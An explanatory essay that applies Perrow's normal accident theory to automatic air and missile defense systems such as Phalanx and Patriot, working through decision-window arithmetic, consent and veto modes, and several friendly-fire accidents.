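# Automatic Engagement in Air and Missile Defense: Phalanx, Aegis, Patriot and the Theory of Normal Accidents

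## What do "complex" and "tightly coupled" mean for a weapon that can fire by itself?

The U.S. Army (2020) defines air and missile defense in its field manual as direct action to destroy hostile aircraft and missiles or make them less effective. Because an incoming missile may leave defenders only seconds to act, some defenses can detect, classify and fire on a target without a human command. Such a defense may also act too quickly for a person to stop it.

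Three American systems show the range of such weapons. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that ships carry for last-ditch defense. Aegis combines the radar, computers and missiles of a cruiser or destroyer, and Patriot is a truck-borne missile battery that protects troops and bases on land. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) report that at least 89 militaries have air defense systems. They argue that operators have moved from active control to passive supervision, and that in some situations the speed of the system and the difficulty of its tasks make human control meaningless. Bode and Watts want new international law on autonomous weapons, and whether control is "meaningful" is partly a political judgment. The change in the operator's job is less open to dispute. The new role is usually called supervisory control, in which a human monitors and corrects an automated process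 instead of performing it.

The risk of this arrangement depends a good deal on the process. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed a way of sorting hazardous technologies, which he published in *Normal Accidents* (1984, reissued 1999). He sorted them by how unpredictably their parts affect one another and how much slack remains when something goes wrong. He argued that where the parts interact unpredictably and there is little slack, some accidents will happen however hard people try to prevent them. Such accidents are rare, but Perrow called them "normal" because they result from the design. He compared them to death, which is normal even though each person dies only once.

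### Interactive complexity

Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of a system can affect one another in ways that are unplanned and hard to see or understand at the time. In a linear system, the parts interact mostly in an expected, visible sequence. Perrow used both words in a technical sense. He classed the production of F-16 fighters as linear, though it is far from simple, and universities as complex, though they need little advanced technology. A warship full of computers may or may not be complex by his definition. He also warned that linear interactions predominate in even the most complex systems, so one system is only more or less complex than another.

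The test of complexity is whether the people on the spot can follow events. If a crane's hook fails above a boiler, nobody planned the result, but the crane operator knows exactly what is coming. Perrow contrasts this with the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis, which grazed a submerged wreck in the Mississippi. The gash happened to lie where a cargo tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, leaked along a shaft into the engine room, evaporated there and exploded. The crew had felt a slight jar at most and had no way of knowing that two unrelated parts of the ship were now connected.

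In a later encyclopedia entry, Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, listed eight features of complex systems, of which four bear most closely on weapons.

One feature of complex systems is the common-mode connection, in which a single part serves several others, so its failure affects all of them at once. Patriot's radar is an example. According to an early U.S. Army manual, *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), one radar searches the sky, detects, identifies and tracks targets, tracks the outgoing missiles and guides them to the target. The Army presented this as a saving, since other systems needed nine radars for the same functions.

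Patriot also has a feedback loop, in which the output of a process returns as its input. Near the end of the missile's flight, the radar illuminates the target, and the missile detects the reflected energy and transmits its aiming error to the ground. A computer there calculates a correction, the radar sends it to the missile, and the cycle repeats until the intercept. The loop makes the missile more accurate, but it still counts toward complexity because a wrong value can travel around a loop and be mistaken for new evidence when it returns.

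Indirect information means that operators know the process only through instruments. Perrow's example comes from NORAD, the North American command that watches for missile attack. NORAD's equipment continuously sent a test message to other command posts to confirm that the channel was open. The message had the same format as an attack warning, with a zero in the space for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip changed the zero to a 2, and bomber crews started their engines. NORAD's staff had no monitor that showed them what the equipment was actually sending.

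The fourth feature is that the people who run a process have a limited understanding of how it behaves. The start-up procedure at one chemical plant was based on the assumption that lower fuel pressure would directly change the temperature at the exit of a unit called a reformer. This was false over part of the pressure range, and an operator who watched only the temperature could easily misjudge the pressure.

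### Tight coupling

Tight coupling means little slack between steps, so that one step forces the next before anyone can intervene. A missile launch clearly shows Perrow's markers of tight coupling: the process cannot wait, its steps come in a fixed order, there is usually only one way to reach the goal, and spare time and equipment are scarce. In the Patriot battery described in the U.S. Army's 1987 manual, the control station sends launch instructions to the launcher, which then runs through an automatic countdown. Guidance data enters the missile's memory during the countdown, the missile launches, and the radar picks it up in flight.

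Perrow's remaining marker concerns buffers, meaning anything that puts time or a barrier between an error and its consequence. People can often improvise a buffer in a loosely coupled system, but in a tightly coupled one they mostly have to rely on those that designers put in beforehand. Three Mile Island was an exception. The operators there kept coolant moving with two pumps that nobody had designed for cooling a reactor core, and one of the pumps ran for days. But those operators had days to work with, while a ship's crew with a missile seconds away has only the buffers already in place, such as a rule that requires human consent or a zone into which the weapon may not fire.

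NORAD's false alarm shows the value of slack, even in a complex system. The failure baffled the staff, who needed a second alarm and a search to find the chip. But they knew within three minutes that the alarm was false, because neither satellites nor radars showed a launch. *Normal Accidents*, an article on Encyclopedia.com, says that interacting failures are not a normal accident if people have enough time to solve the problem before it becomes critical.

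*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a tightly coupled system as one whose parts each have close links to many others, and concludes that tight coupling leads to interactive complexity. That follows if coupling means the number of links, but most of Perrow's markers describe time, which is the more useful measure for a weapon that fires in seconds. Tight coupling in this sense need not lead to complexity, because a process can be very fast and still run in a simple sequence.

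Their other argument, that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately decoupled it, is harder to dismiss. Controllers work in separate sectors with few, controlled handoffs, and aircraft are kept far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. Perrow interpreted the history of air traffic control similarly. So people at least partly choose how tightly a system is coupled, although an air defense crew has less freedom than a controller because the attacker sets part of the timetable.

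### Four kinds of system

A system can pass one of Perrow's tests and fail the other, so together they give four quadrants.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear power plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line | University |

The dam is the most relevant example for an automatic gun. It is tightly coupled because once it fails, nobody can hold back the water while deciding what to do. It is also linear. An interview from the Rotman School of Management describes how a dam tender could walk up to the crest, open a gate and make sure that the right gate was moving. A university is complex but loosely coupled. Its parts constantly interact in unexpected ways, but a substitute can cover for an absent teacher, and a dean can retract a bad decision. An assembly line is linear and loosely coupled. A failure in the middle will not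 combine unexpectedly with one near the end, and there is usually time to fix either. Of these examples, only the nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

Perrow put military early warning in the same quadrant as the nuclear plant. In his encyclopedia entry, he lists weapon systems among the technologies the theory covers and suggests missile defenses in outer space as a newer candidate, but his chart does not include a ship's gun or an air defense battery. He positioned the chart's entries by judgment, not measurement, and later praised a study of chemical plants for finding a workable way to measure complexity and coupling.

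### System accidents and component failures

Perrow used the term system accident, or normal accident, only for an accident caused by several failures interacting in a way nobody anticipated. His main example is Three Mile Island, where four things failed. Three had failed before, the fourth was a newly installed safety device, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together, the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training.

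A component failure accident, in which one failure leads to harm along a path that designers could foresee, is much more common. *Machine Failing*, a 2024 article on military software, recounts an example from the 1991 Gulf War, when a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud missile that struck a U.S. barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. Army investigators traced the failure to a timing error that made tracking less precise when the computer ran for long periods without a restart. Specialists had already written a patch, but they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long and gave the patch low priority. The system may well have been complex and tightly coupled, but the accident did not depend on either property.

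The number of deaths does not distinguish a system accident from a component failure accident. Perrow denied that Bhopal, Chernobyl, the loss of the Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were true system accidents, because in each case people had made large, avoidable mistakes. The remedies differ because a component failure can be addressed by repairing the part, training the crew or installing a patch, while the same steps may accomplish little after a system accident. The next system accident will combine different failures, and an extra safety device adds another part that can interact with the rest. Dulac and colleagues agree that safety devices can add interactions, but they think Perrow's conclusion was too gloomy, since engineers can also remove hazards and simplify designs.

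In systems that rely on software, accidents can also happen when every component works as its designers intended but the combination is unsafe. Perrow's definition refers to failures, so a strict reader could say that such cases fall outside it. This matters for the two best-known disasters in this field, the 1988 shootdown of an Iranian airliner by the cruiser USS Vincennes and the Patriot fratricides of 2003, in which batteries shot down friendly aircraft by mistake.

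### Who should decide

Perrow's two properties require opposite ways of distributing authority in an organization. A tightly coupled system needs central control, because events move fast in a fixed order and only the people at the top have a complete view of them. When a system is complex, the operators near the trouble need discretion, because only they can make sense of an odd combination of small failures. A system with both properties needs both arrangements, but Perrow admitted that "we could not find a way to have both."

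The layout of a Patriot battalion creates this problem. Each battery has a control station whose crew works directly with its own radar and launchers, and a coordination center above them directs up to six batteries. The center has a better view of the whole region, but a battery's crew is better placed to notice its own radar behaving strangely.

Automatic firing is one way out of the dilemma, but it favors one side. Perrow described an engineering view that people close to a disturbance cannot act quickly enough or understand enough, so designers should give as many tasks as possible to machines. He classed this as centralization. A firing rule in software fits the description well because the people who wrote it decided, perhaps years in advance, what would count as a target. The operator's knowledge of the situation can affect the decision to fire only if the design allows it.

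### From detection to assessment

An engagement is an attempt to shoot down a particular target. Manuals divide it up differently, but seven steps cover most cases.

1. **Detect.** A radar or another sensor picks up an object.
2. **Form a track.** The computer joins successive detections into a track, its running record of one detected object: position, speed, course and assigned identity.
3. **Identify.** The system or an operator decides whose the object is. The Patriot software of 1987 had six labels: friend, true friend, assumed friend, special friend, unknown and hostile.
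4. **Classify.** The system or an operator decides what kind of object it is, for example an airplane, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile. An anti-radiation missile homes on a radar's emissions and so is a direct threat to the battery itself.
5. **Assign a weapon.** The system or an operator ranks the targets by urgency and matches a gun or missile to each.
6. **Fire.** The weapon shoots and, if it is a guided missile, the system steers it toward the target.
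7. **Assess.** The system or the crew judges whether the target is destroyed. If it is not, the engagement returns to an earlier step.

On paper, this sequence is as linear as an assembly line, but two features make that less certain. Every step after the second relies on the track, so an operator studying the screen sees a record of the aircraft and cannot check it against the aircraft itself. The steps also share equipment, as the Patriot radar shows, so a fault that corrupts the track may also corrupt the evidence that would have revealed the fault.

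Identification is the step that relies most on indirect information. Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a coded radio query to which a friendly aircraft's transponder, an automatic radio set, should reply. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence proves very little. The aircraft may be hostile, but its transponder may also be broken, switched off or set to the wrong code, or it may be a civilian airplane with no military codes. Despite its name, IFF can identify only friends, so judging that an aircraft is hostile requires other evidence, such as its course, speed and height.

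### Consent and veto

Consent means the weapon fires only if a human approves, while veto means a human can stop a shot already under way. The three usual modes of operation differ in which of these powers they give the operator.

In manual mode, the operators use the radar picture to help them choose the target and the weapon, then fire it themselves. In semi-automatic mode, the system prepares and recommends the shot, and a human must consent before it fires. In automatic mode, the system fires on targets that meet its criteria unless a human stops it. Practice can differ somewhat from these definitions. In the U.S. Army's account of Patriot, operators in semi-automatic mode selected and engaged targets that the system had already detected and processed, which is somewhat more than approving a recommendation. In automatic mode, they mainly monitored the system and could override it.

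If the operator hesitates in semi-automatic mode, the system doesn't fire, and an incoming missile may get through. In automatic mode the system fires unless the operator stops it, so hesitating could kill the people aboard a misidentified airliner. Which default is safer depends on how likely each mistake is and how much harm it would do.

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, similarly distinguishes machines that stop and wait for approval from machines that continue unless a supervisor halts them. He regards the approval requirement as a natural fail-safe. With supervised machines, he notes, some delay is likely before a failure is corrected, because the operator first has to understand that something is wrong. He adds a third category, full autonomy, in which the operator cannot observe and correct the machine in time. By that standard, an automatic mode with a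 veto is in practice fully autonomous if the engagement is over before a person can grasp what is happening.

Patriot had one setting for engagement and another for identification, which could be automatic or manual. A crew could therefore keep the decision to fire while the software decided what each track was. An operator who consents to fire on a track marked "hostile" makes a real decision, but may add no independent check on whether the track is hostile.

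Each weapon therefore raises two questions that its manual is not enough to answer. Do its steps affect one another only in the planned order, or can an error in one track, radar or neighboring unit appear where nobody is looking for it? Once the sequence has started, can anyone interrupt it in the time left?

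## How much time does an engagement allow, and what sets the limit?

An attacker chooses how fast and how low a missile flies and how many arrive together. The defender chooses the radar, the computers, the interceptors and the rule about who must approve a shot. Both sets of choices use up time, so the coupling of an engagement is partly threat-imposed and partly design-imposed. A short calculation helps to separate the two. The decision window, meaning the time a person has to consent to a shot or veto it, is:

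decision window = (detection range − last useful intercept range) ÷ target speed − machine time

Detection range is the distance at which the defender first picks up the target. The last useful intercept range is the closest distance at which destroying the target still does some good. It is greater than zero because the wreckage of a missile keeps flying. In *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats*, a 1993 article on the U.S. Navy's plans, Ousborne warns that debris from a very close intercept may damage the ship. The difference between the two ranges, divided by the target's speed, is the total time available. Machine time is the time the equipment needs to form a track, calculate, launch, and fly the interceptor to the meeting point. Subtracting it from the total gives the time left for a person to decide. If the result is zero or less, the weapon cannot wait for a person and still hit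 the target in time.

### A missile just above the waves

A sea-skimming missile flies a few meters above the water, where the curve of the Earth hides it from a ship's radar for most of its flight. It comes into view at the radar horizon:

radar horizon in km = 4.12 × (√radar height + √target height), with heights in meters

Multiplying the two square roots by 4.12 gives the distances from the radar and from the missile to the point where the line between them just touches the sea. The factor is calculated from the Earth's radius, which is increased by a third because air normally bends radar waves slightly downward. According to RF Essentials' *Radar Horizon Calculation for Low-Altitude Detection*, a temperature inversion can extend the horizon, while other weather conditions shorten it.

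For a radar 20 m above the water and a missile flying at 5 m, the radar horizon is about 27.6 km away. A missile at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 92 seconds, and one at 900 m/s covers it in 31 seconds.

Figures for real missiles are similar. Smith (2010), in *Using Kill-Chain Analysis to Develop Surface Ship CONOPS*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis based on unclassified data, assumed a radar 17 m high. By his figures, a French Exocet MM38 flying 3 m above the sea would hit the ship 79 seconds after crossing the horizon, and a Russian Sunburn at three times the speed of sound would hit after 24 seconds. A Chinese Silkworm would take about 214 seconds, mainly because it flies at 100 m, though it is also a little slower than the Exocet. The National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) explains that cruising at high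 altitude makes detection more likely but saves fuel and extends a missile's range.

These times are close to the best a ship can expect from its own radar in normal weather. In Smith's model, detection at the horizon is almost certain, but Ousborne stresses that radar clutter near land and a missile's small reflection can delay detection.

The decision window is shorter than the time to impact. Smith lists a minimum range of 1.5 km for the short-range missile on U.S. destroyers. If the ship's interceptor has that minimum range and the equipment needs ten seconds in all, the window is about 77 seconds for the slower missile and 19 for the faster one. A crew that used up either window would have only one shot.

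Most crews would want time for another shot in case they missed. Smith assumes that a ship fires, checks the result and fires again if necessary, with ten seconds between shots. If the interceptor flies at 1,200 m/s and the ship fires as soon as its equipment is ready, the ship gets about four shots at the slower missile but one at the faster. Any time a person spends deciding leaves less time for these shots.

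### Inside the gun's reach

If the interceptors miss, a ship may still have its Phalanx gun. Smith puts its range at 1.5 km, which agrees with the effective range of 1,625 yards in the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *MK-15 Phalanx CIWS*. A missile at 300 m/s crosses that distance in five seconds, and one at 900 m/s in 1.7 seconds. If the gun has to destroy the missile at least 500 m from the ship, the times fall to 3.3 and 1.1 seconds, and its rounds take about half a second to travel 500 m.

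That leaves no realistic time for a person to approve each target. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* fact sheet describes Phalanx as automatically detecting, evaluating, tracking and engaging targets, then assessing whether it has destroyed them. The crew has to decide earlier, when it puts the gun in automatic mode.

The destroyer USS Gravely came close to this limit on January 30, 2024, in the Red Sea, where Yemen's Houthi movement was attacking ships. Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) reports that the destroyer used Phalanx to shoot down an anti-ship cruise missile. *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024) puts the speed of such missiles at around 1,100 km/h, or just over 300 m/s. At that speed, a missile one nautical mile away is about six seconds from impact. The Maritime Executive's *Houthi Missile Got Within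 a Mile of a U.S. Navy Destroyer* notes that the U.S. command did not say whether the missile was heading for the Gravely.

Destroyers had previously intercepted these missiles at eight miles or more, according to The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*. That would have left about 42 seconds before impact. A defense official declined to tell Military Times why the Gravely had used its gun instead of a longer-range weapon, so it isn't clear whether late detection, a failed shot or something else caused the delay.

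### Ballistic missiles and unidentified aircraft

A ballistic missile climbs far above the horizon, so the curve of the Earth matters much less, but the missile is very fast. In a *60 Minutes* report from early 2024 (Rev, *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*), Vice Admiral Brad Cooper put the speed of Houthi anti-ship ballistic missiles at about 3,000 miles an hour, or 1,340 m/s. The captain of the destroyer USS Mason said he could see one coming one to two minutes out, or 80 to 160 km away at that speed, and had 9 to 15 seconds to decide what to do. He did not account for the rest of the time, but presumably the ship's equipment and the interceptor's flight take up much of it.

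Patriot crews had about the same warning on June 23, 2025, when Iran fired short- and medium-range ballistic missiles at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the crews expected to have about 120 seconds to succeed or fail. He also said they had "only seconds to make complex decisions" (Lopez, 2025, *'Historically successful' strike on Iranian nuclear site*). The figures from the Red Sea and Qatar are rough, since officers gave them in interviews and briefings that praised their crews.

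An unidentified aircraft can leave the crew much more time. Smith lists a range of 167 km for the main radar on a U.S. destroyer. An aircraft at 250 m/s, roughly the cruising speed of an airliner, would need 11 minutes to fly that far. But the last useful intercept range depends on what the aircraft is. If it carries an air-launched Exocet, which Smith credits with a range of 70 km, the crew will want to shoot it down before it comes within 70 km. Subtracting about 80 seconds of machine time, most of it the interceptor's flight, leaves a decision window of about five minutes. If the aircraft is an airliner, no intercept is useful at any range, so the crew has to spend the window finding out what the aircraft is.

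The window can also be much shorter than five minutes, because an aircraft that takes off from an airfield near the ship may first appear well inside 167 km. Ousborne notes that close to shore, warning times are short and civilian air traffic is heavy.

The same destroyer could face all of these targets:

| Target | Speed | Detection range | Time to reach the ship | Decision window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
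| Slower sea-skimming missile | 300 m/s | 27.6 km | 92 s | About 77 s |
| Faster sea-skimming missile | 900 m/s | 27.6 km | 31 s | About 19 s |
| Houthi ballistic missile | About 1,340 m/s | 80–160 km | 60–120 s | 9–15 s |
| Unidentified aircraft | 250 m/s | 167 km | 11 min | About 5 min |

Bode and Watts argue that speed can make human control meaningless. This is convincing for a missile within range of Phalanx, but much less so for an aircraft that the crew detects at long range.

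### More targets than one person can clear

The windows in the table apply to one target at a time. If each consent takes 10 seconds and the window is 30 seconds, one operator can approve fire on three simultaneous targets. In semi-automatic mode, the ship would not fire at a fourth. Two operators could approve fire on six if they divided the targets without confusion and the ship could guide that many interceptors at once. Ousborne says that many frigates, destroyers and amphibious ships have a limited number of fire control channels, the equipment that directs weapons to their targets. On such a ship, a second operator might add little.

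The spacing of the targets matters more than their total number. One operator could in principle handle a long attack if a new target appeared only every ten seconds. Attackers therefore have reason to bunch their weapons. Ousborne found French and Swedish manufacturers promoting missiles that could adjust their thrust or route to arrive almost together. The Houthis have combined ballistic missiles with cruise missiles and drones, according to The War Zone's *Navy Has Fired Around 100 Standard Series Missiles At Houthi Drones, Missiles*. Such a mixture also forces a crew to handle different time windows at once.

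Most published figures for recent attacks count weapons over a day or longer, so they are weak evidence about saturation. According to the *60 Minutes* report, the U.S. Navy shot down more than 95 drones and missiles in about three months, or roughly one a day. The Maritime Executive reports that the British destroyer HMS Diamond shot down seven drones on January 9, 2024, during a large attack. CENTCOM (2024), the U.S. military command for the Middle East, announced that two destroyers had defeated three ballistic missiles, three drones and a cruise missile in the Gulf of Aden between November 30 and December 1.

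Seven consents at ten seconds each take 70 seconds, which an operator could easily spare over a day or two. But if the three ballistic missiles had arrived together, one operator with a 15-second window could have approved engaging only one of them. CENTCOM did not say how close together they arrived.

The attack on Al Udeid was more concentrated. Lopez reports that Caine said the military believed the defense was the largest single Patriot engagement in U.S. history, but would not say how many interceptors the crews fired. About 44 American soldiers operated two batteries, alongside Qatari crews. Even an operator who spent all 120 seconds giving consent could have given only 12 approvals at ten seconds each.

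Automatic mode removes the queue because no target has to wait for approval, but it doesn't make the operator any faster. Someone who needs 10 seconds to check a track can still check only three in 30 seconds, and the system may fire on the rest before anyone has looked at them. Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a system could do before an operator corrects it, and he lists the system's speed as one factor.

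A crew under attack has good reason to accept that risk when almost everything approaching it is hostile. However, the accounts from the Mason and Al Udeid describe officers making decisions under pressure and do not mention a switch to automatic mode. The argument that large salvos push crews toward automatic mode is based more on the arithmetic than on these reports.

### What a designer or commander can change

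The defender cannot control the target's speed, altitude or arrival time, but can detect it earlier. A taller mast helps only slightly. Raising the radar from 20 to 30 m extends the horizon for a missile at 5 m to 31.8 km, which adds 14 seconds of warning at 300 m/s and less than 5 at 900 m/s. A radar on an aircraft at 3,000 m could detect the same missile from about 235 km away, but the ship would then rely on a data link.

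Ousborne proposed putting an infrared sensor high on the mast. He expected that in some conditions it would detect small supersonic missiles at nearly twice the range of the search radars then in use. He also described radar upgrades that would form a track in less than one second instead of several. A few extra seconds matter when the whole window is 19 seconds, and designers can use them to give the operator more time or to fire sooner.

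A commander can add operators, change the default mode or settle some decisions before the attack. Ousborne recommended that crews set rules in advance to suit the threat, because he doubted they could react to it in real time. Warning of an attack makes this easier. In the *60 Minutes* report, Rear Admiral Marc Miguez said a surveillance drone often appeared five or ten minutes before a Houthi missile. At Al Udeid, the military saw signs of an attack that morning and moved most people off the base. The Patriot crews there had orders to point their launchers north. Such warning gives the commander time to choose a mode and put enough people at the consoles, although it doesn't lengthen the time available to engage a particular missile.

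The coupling imposed by the threat also depends partly on where the defender is. Smith calls staying out of range the best defense against missiles launched from land, but acknowledges that a ship near a hostile coast cannot always do so. A Patriot battery guarding an air base has even less choice about its position.

Once a missile is within range of Phalanx, there is too little time for a person to approve each engagement, even with more operators. Any human decision must come earlier, or the ship must stop the missile farther out. When an unidentified aircraft is several minutes away, a commander can require human approval before firing, but the value of that approval depends on whether the crew can use the time to identify the aircraft.

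## Is a stand-alone gun such as Phalanx a linear system?

Phalanx is the automatic weapon most like Perrow's dam. It is tightly coupled because it has only seconds to work, but it has few parts, and they act in a short, fixed order. It should therefore be linear if any automatic air defense is. But in its best-known accidents its rounds hit two American ships and brought down an American aircraft, so the linear label needs to be checked against those accidents.

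### Inside the mounting

Phalanx is a six-barreled 20 mm gun with its own radars in a dome on top. According to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*, a single mounting performs every task from search to cease-fire, whereas many other close-in guns rely on separate systems for these tasks. Phalanx needs little deck space or wiring, so a navy can install it on almost any ship, from a patrol boat to an aircraft carrier.

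The dome holds a search antenna and a tracking antenna. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) lists the search radar as a type that filters out echoes from stationary objects. Once the search radar has found a moving object, the tracking radar takes over. It measures the object's speed from the change in the echo's frequency and finds the object's direction by comparing several beams from the same pulse.

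The computer then evaluates the threat by checking whether the object is coming closer, whether its speed lies between a lower and an upper limit, and whether its path, allowing for a turn, could bring it to the ship. All of these tests concern motion. In its original form, the gun has no IFF equipment and does not determine whose the object is. Its designers meant it to shoot at fast, low-flying aircraft as well as missiles, so a friendly jet that flies low and fast toward the ship can pass every test.

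When the gun fires, its tracking radar follows the outgoing rounds as well as the target. The computer measures the angle between them and corrects the aim to reduce it, a method called closed-loop spotting. If the rounds pass 5 m to the left of a missile 1,000 m away, the error is 5 milliradians, and the gun shifts its aim right by that amount.

The correction comes slightly late. The National Academies give the rounds a muzzle velocity of 1.1 km/s. If a missile approaching at 300 m/s is 1,000 m away when the gun opens fire, the first rounds reach it after about 0.7 seconds, ignoring drag. At 3,000 rounds a minute, the gun has fired about 36 rounds by then, and the correction can affect only later rounds. The gun also scatters its rounds slightly on purpose, to make up for small errors in aim.

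This feedback loop adds little complexity because it starts and ends in one mounting, takes about a second and adjusts only the aim. It cannot correct the choice of target, so if the radar has locked on to the wrong object, closed-loop spotting makes the gun more likely to hit it.

After a burst, the computer assesses whether the target is still a threat and either stops or continues firing. FAS lists a magazine of 989 rounds for the early guns and 1,550 for later ones, which fire 4,500 rounds a minute. Both versions have enough ammunition for about 20 seconds of firing in total.

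### What the operator can do, and when

The crew controls the gun from a panel near the mounting or from another in the combat information center, the room where officers follow the battle. The gun has an automatic mode and a manual one. In manual mode, which is actually semi-automatic, the computer picks out a threat and recommends firing, and the operator fires the gun.

An operator can also override the gun and make it break off an engagement, but has very little time to do so. The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996) reported that on a "hair trigger" setting Phalanx can fire two seconds after it detects a target. In those two seconds the operator would have to notice the target, recognize it as friendly and reach the control. A later override can still cut the burst short, but the gun fires another 50 rounds for each second of delay, or 75 with the later guns.

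The choice of mode therefore matters more than the veto, but a crew cannot leave Phalanx in automatic mode permanently. The first ship to deploy Phalanx was the carrier USS America, in 1980, and a carrier's own aircraft regularly fly back toward it.

Later Phalanx guns give the operator better information than a radar signal. Military Wiki's *Phalanx CIWS*, a volunteer-edited article, describes an infrared camera on the Block 1B version that lets an operator identify a target by sight. It dates the upgrade of every U.S. Navy gun to about 2015. The Navy added the camera mainly for small boats, helicopters and slow aircraft, which give the operator time to look. The camera does little to help the operator judge a missile a few seconds from impact.

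### Why the gun looks linear

The strongest evidence that Phalanx is linear is how little it shares with the rest of the ship. A fault in Patriot's shared radar affects the whole battery, but a fault in Phalanx's tracking radar would disable only the gun, and the ship would keep its main radar and its missiles. At least in the original design, the gun also finds its own targets, so a false track in the ship's main computers cannot misdirect it.

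The gun's purpose is equally narrow, which is to protect one ship from objects that are close and getting closer. It can fail in two obvious ways, by not firing when it should or by firing at something it should not. A new sailor could understand both dangers after a short explanation. Perrow would not have said the same of the dangers in a nuclear plant's control room.

The gun protects a small area, and few objects are usually within its effective range of the ship. This also supports calling it a linear system, though less than it seems to. The National Academies give a range from 5 km down to 300 m, and a round that misses at 1.5 km keeps going, so the gun can do harm over a much larger area than it defends.

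Bode and Watts object to a common assumption that air defenses pose no special problem because they operate under strict limits. Phalanx's limits on range and target motion are real and make the gun more predictable, but they do less to protect anyone friendly who is within them or just beyond the target.

### El Paso and Iwo Jima, 1989

On October 11, 1989, two U.S. amphibious ships, the El Paso and the Iwo Jima, were in a routine gunnery exercise in the Atlantic, about 80 miles southeast of Norfolk, Virginia. At around 4:30 p.m., shrapnel or rounds from the El Paso's Phalanx struck the Iwo Jima, killing its 32-year-old navigator, Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, and injuring another sailor.

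The Navy's first statement did not explain how this happened. In a widely repeated account, the gun hit a target drone, then fired at it again as it fell toward the sea, and the second burst hit the Iwo Jima's bridge. Nobody in that account seems to have ordered the second burst, which suggests that the gun was in automatic mode.

If the account is right, the gun probably did what its designers intended. Wreckage from a missile can still hit a ship, so it may make sense to fire another burst at a falling target that keeps coming closer. That rule is sensible for a ship alone on the ocean but dangerous when another ship is behind the target, because the computer tracks the target and its own rounds but does not check what lies beyond them.

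The gun, the drone and the second ship interacted in a way that was easy to foresee. Anyone who runs a rifle range clears the ground behind the target because bullets continue past it. By Perrow's definitions this looks like a component failure accident, in which the component that failed was the arrangement of the exercise.

### Jarrett and Missouri, 1991

The second accident is harder to classify because the published accounts disagree about what triggered it. They agree that on February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri was shelling Iraqi positions with the frigate USS Jarrett nearby. They also agree that the Jarrett's Phalanx was in automatic mode and fired at chaff, the radar-reflecting material that ships launch to confuse incoming missiles.

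According to the US Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents*, this happened during a real attack. Iraq fired a Silkworm missile, the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot it down, and the Missouri launched chaff. The Jarrett's gun then "malfunctioned" and fired a quick burst at the chaff. The Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds struck the battleship. Three bounced off, one passed through an empty guest berth, and nobody was hurt. Military Wiki's *USS Jarrett (FFG-33)* also places the firing during the missile attack.

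The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places the Jarrett's firing later the same day, after the Gloucester had left. Iraqi troops had blown up an oil well, and the crew of another British destroyer, HMS Exeter, saw the smoke and warned the other ships of a probable missile. The Missouri launched chaff, which fell between the battleship and the Jarrett. The Jarrett's gun, which the crew had already set to engage automatically, locked on to the chaff and fired.

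Choosing between the two accounts is difficult. The Department of Defense's is more official, but it deals mainly with soldiers' exposure to depleted uranium, and its description of the damage relies on the executive officer's recollections. The War Zone's is more specific about which ships were present and why they raised the alarm.

Perrow's theory would classify the accident differently depending on which account is correct. On the official account, one machine malfunctioned, which would make this a component failure accident. The gun's design offers some support for this, since chaff drifts with the wind and should usually be too slow to pass the speed test. On the other account, a lookout's mistake on one ship prompted a reasonable precaution on a second, which gave a gun on a third a target. This could have happened without any equipment failing. It is much closer to a system accident,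 although it is debatable whether it meets Perrow's requirement of several failures.

Either way, designers could have foreseen part of the sequence. Chaff works because it produces strong radar echoes, and Phalanx finds its targets by radar. It was less obvious that a defensive measure on one ship could set off a gun on another. The Jarrett's crew had chosen automatic mode to deal with a missile, but in that mode the gun could also engage whatever the Missouri put in the air.

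The Department of Defense puts the Jarrett two to three miles from the Missouri, or at least 3 km, about twice the gun's effective range. At that distance the rounds had lost most of their energy, which helps explain why most of them only dented the battleship. A crew that assumed Phalanx could affect only the nearest 1.5 km of sea would have considered the Missouri safe.

### Yugiri and the A-6, 1996

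In June 1996, the Japanese destroyer Yugiri was taking part in a multinational exercise in the Pacific, west of Hawaii. A U.S. Navy A-6 attack aircraft was towing a target for the ship's two Phalanx guns. One of the guns fired on the aircraft instead. Both aviators ejected, and the Yugiri's crew picked them up within minutes.

Japanese defense officials initially suspected a malfunction, telling reporters that the gun was supposed to be programmed so that it could not shoot down the plane, and that something had gone wrong. The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996) reports that Japan's official investigation, released that October, instead attributed the shootdown to human error. The investigators found that the gunnery officer had given the order to fire before anyone contacted the aircraft to confirm its position. They also faulted the captain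 for not noticing the mistake.

The finding does not show which mode the gun was in. An order to fire could have been an instruction for an operator to press the button, or permission for the gun to select its own target. In either case, a human consented before the check that was meant to justify that consent.

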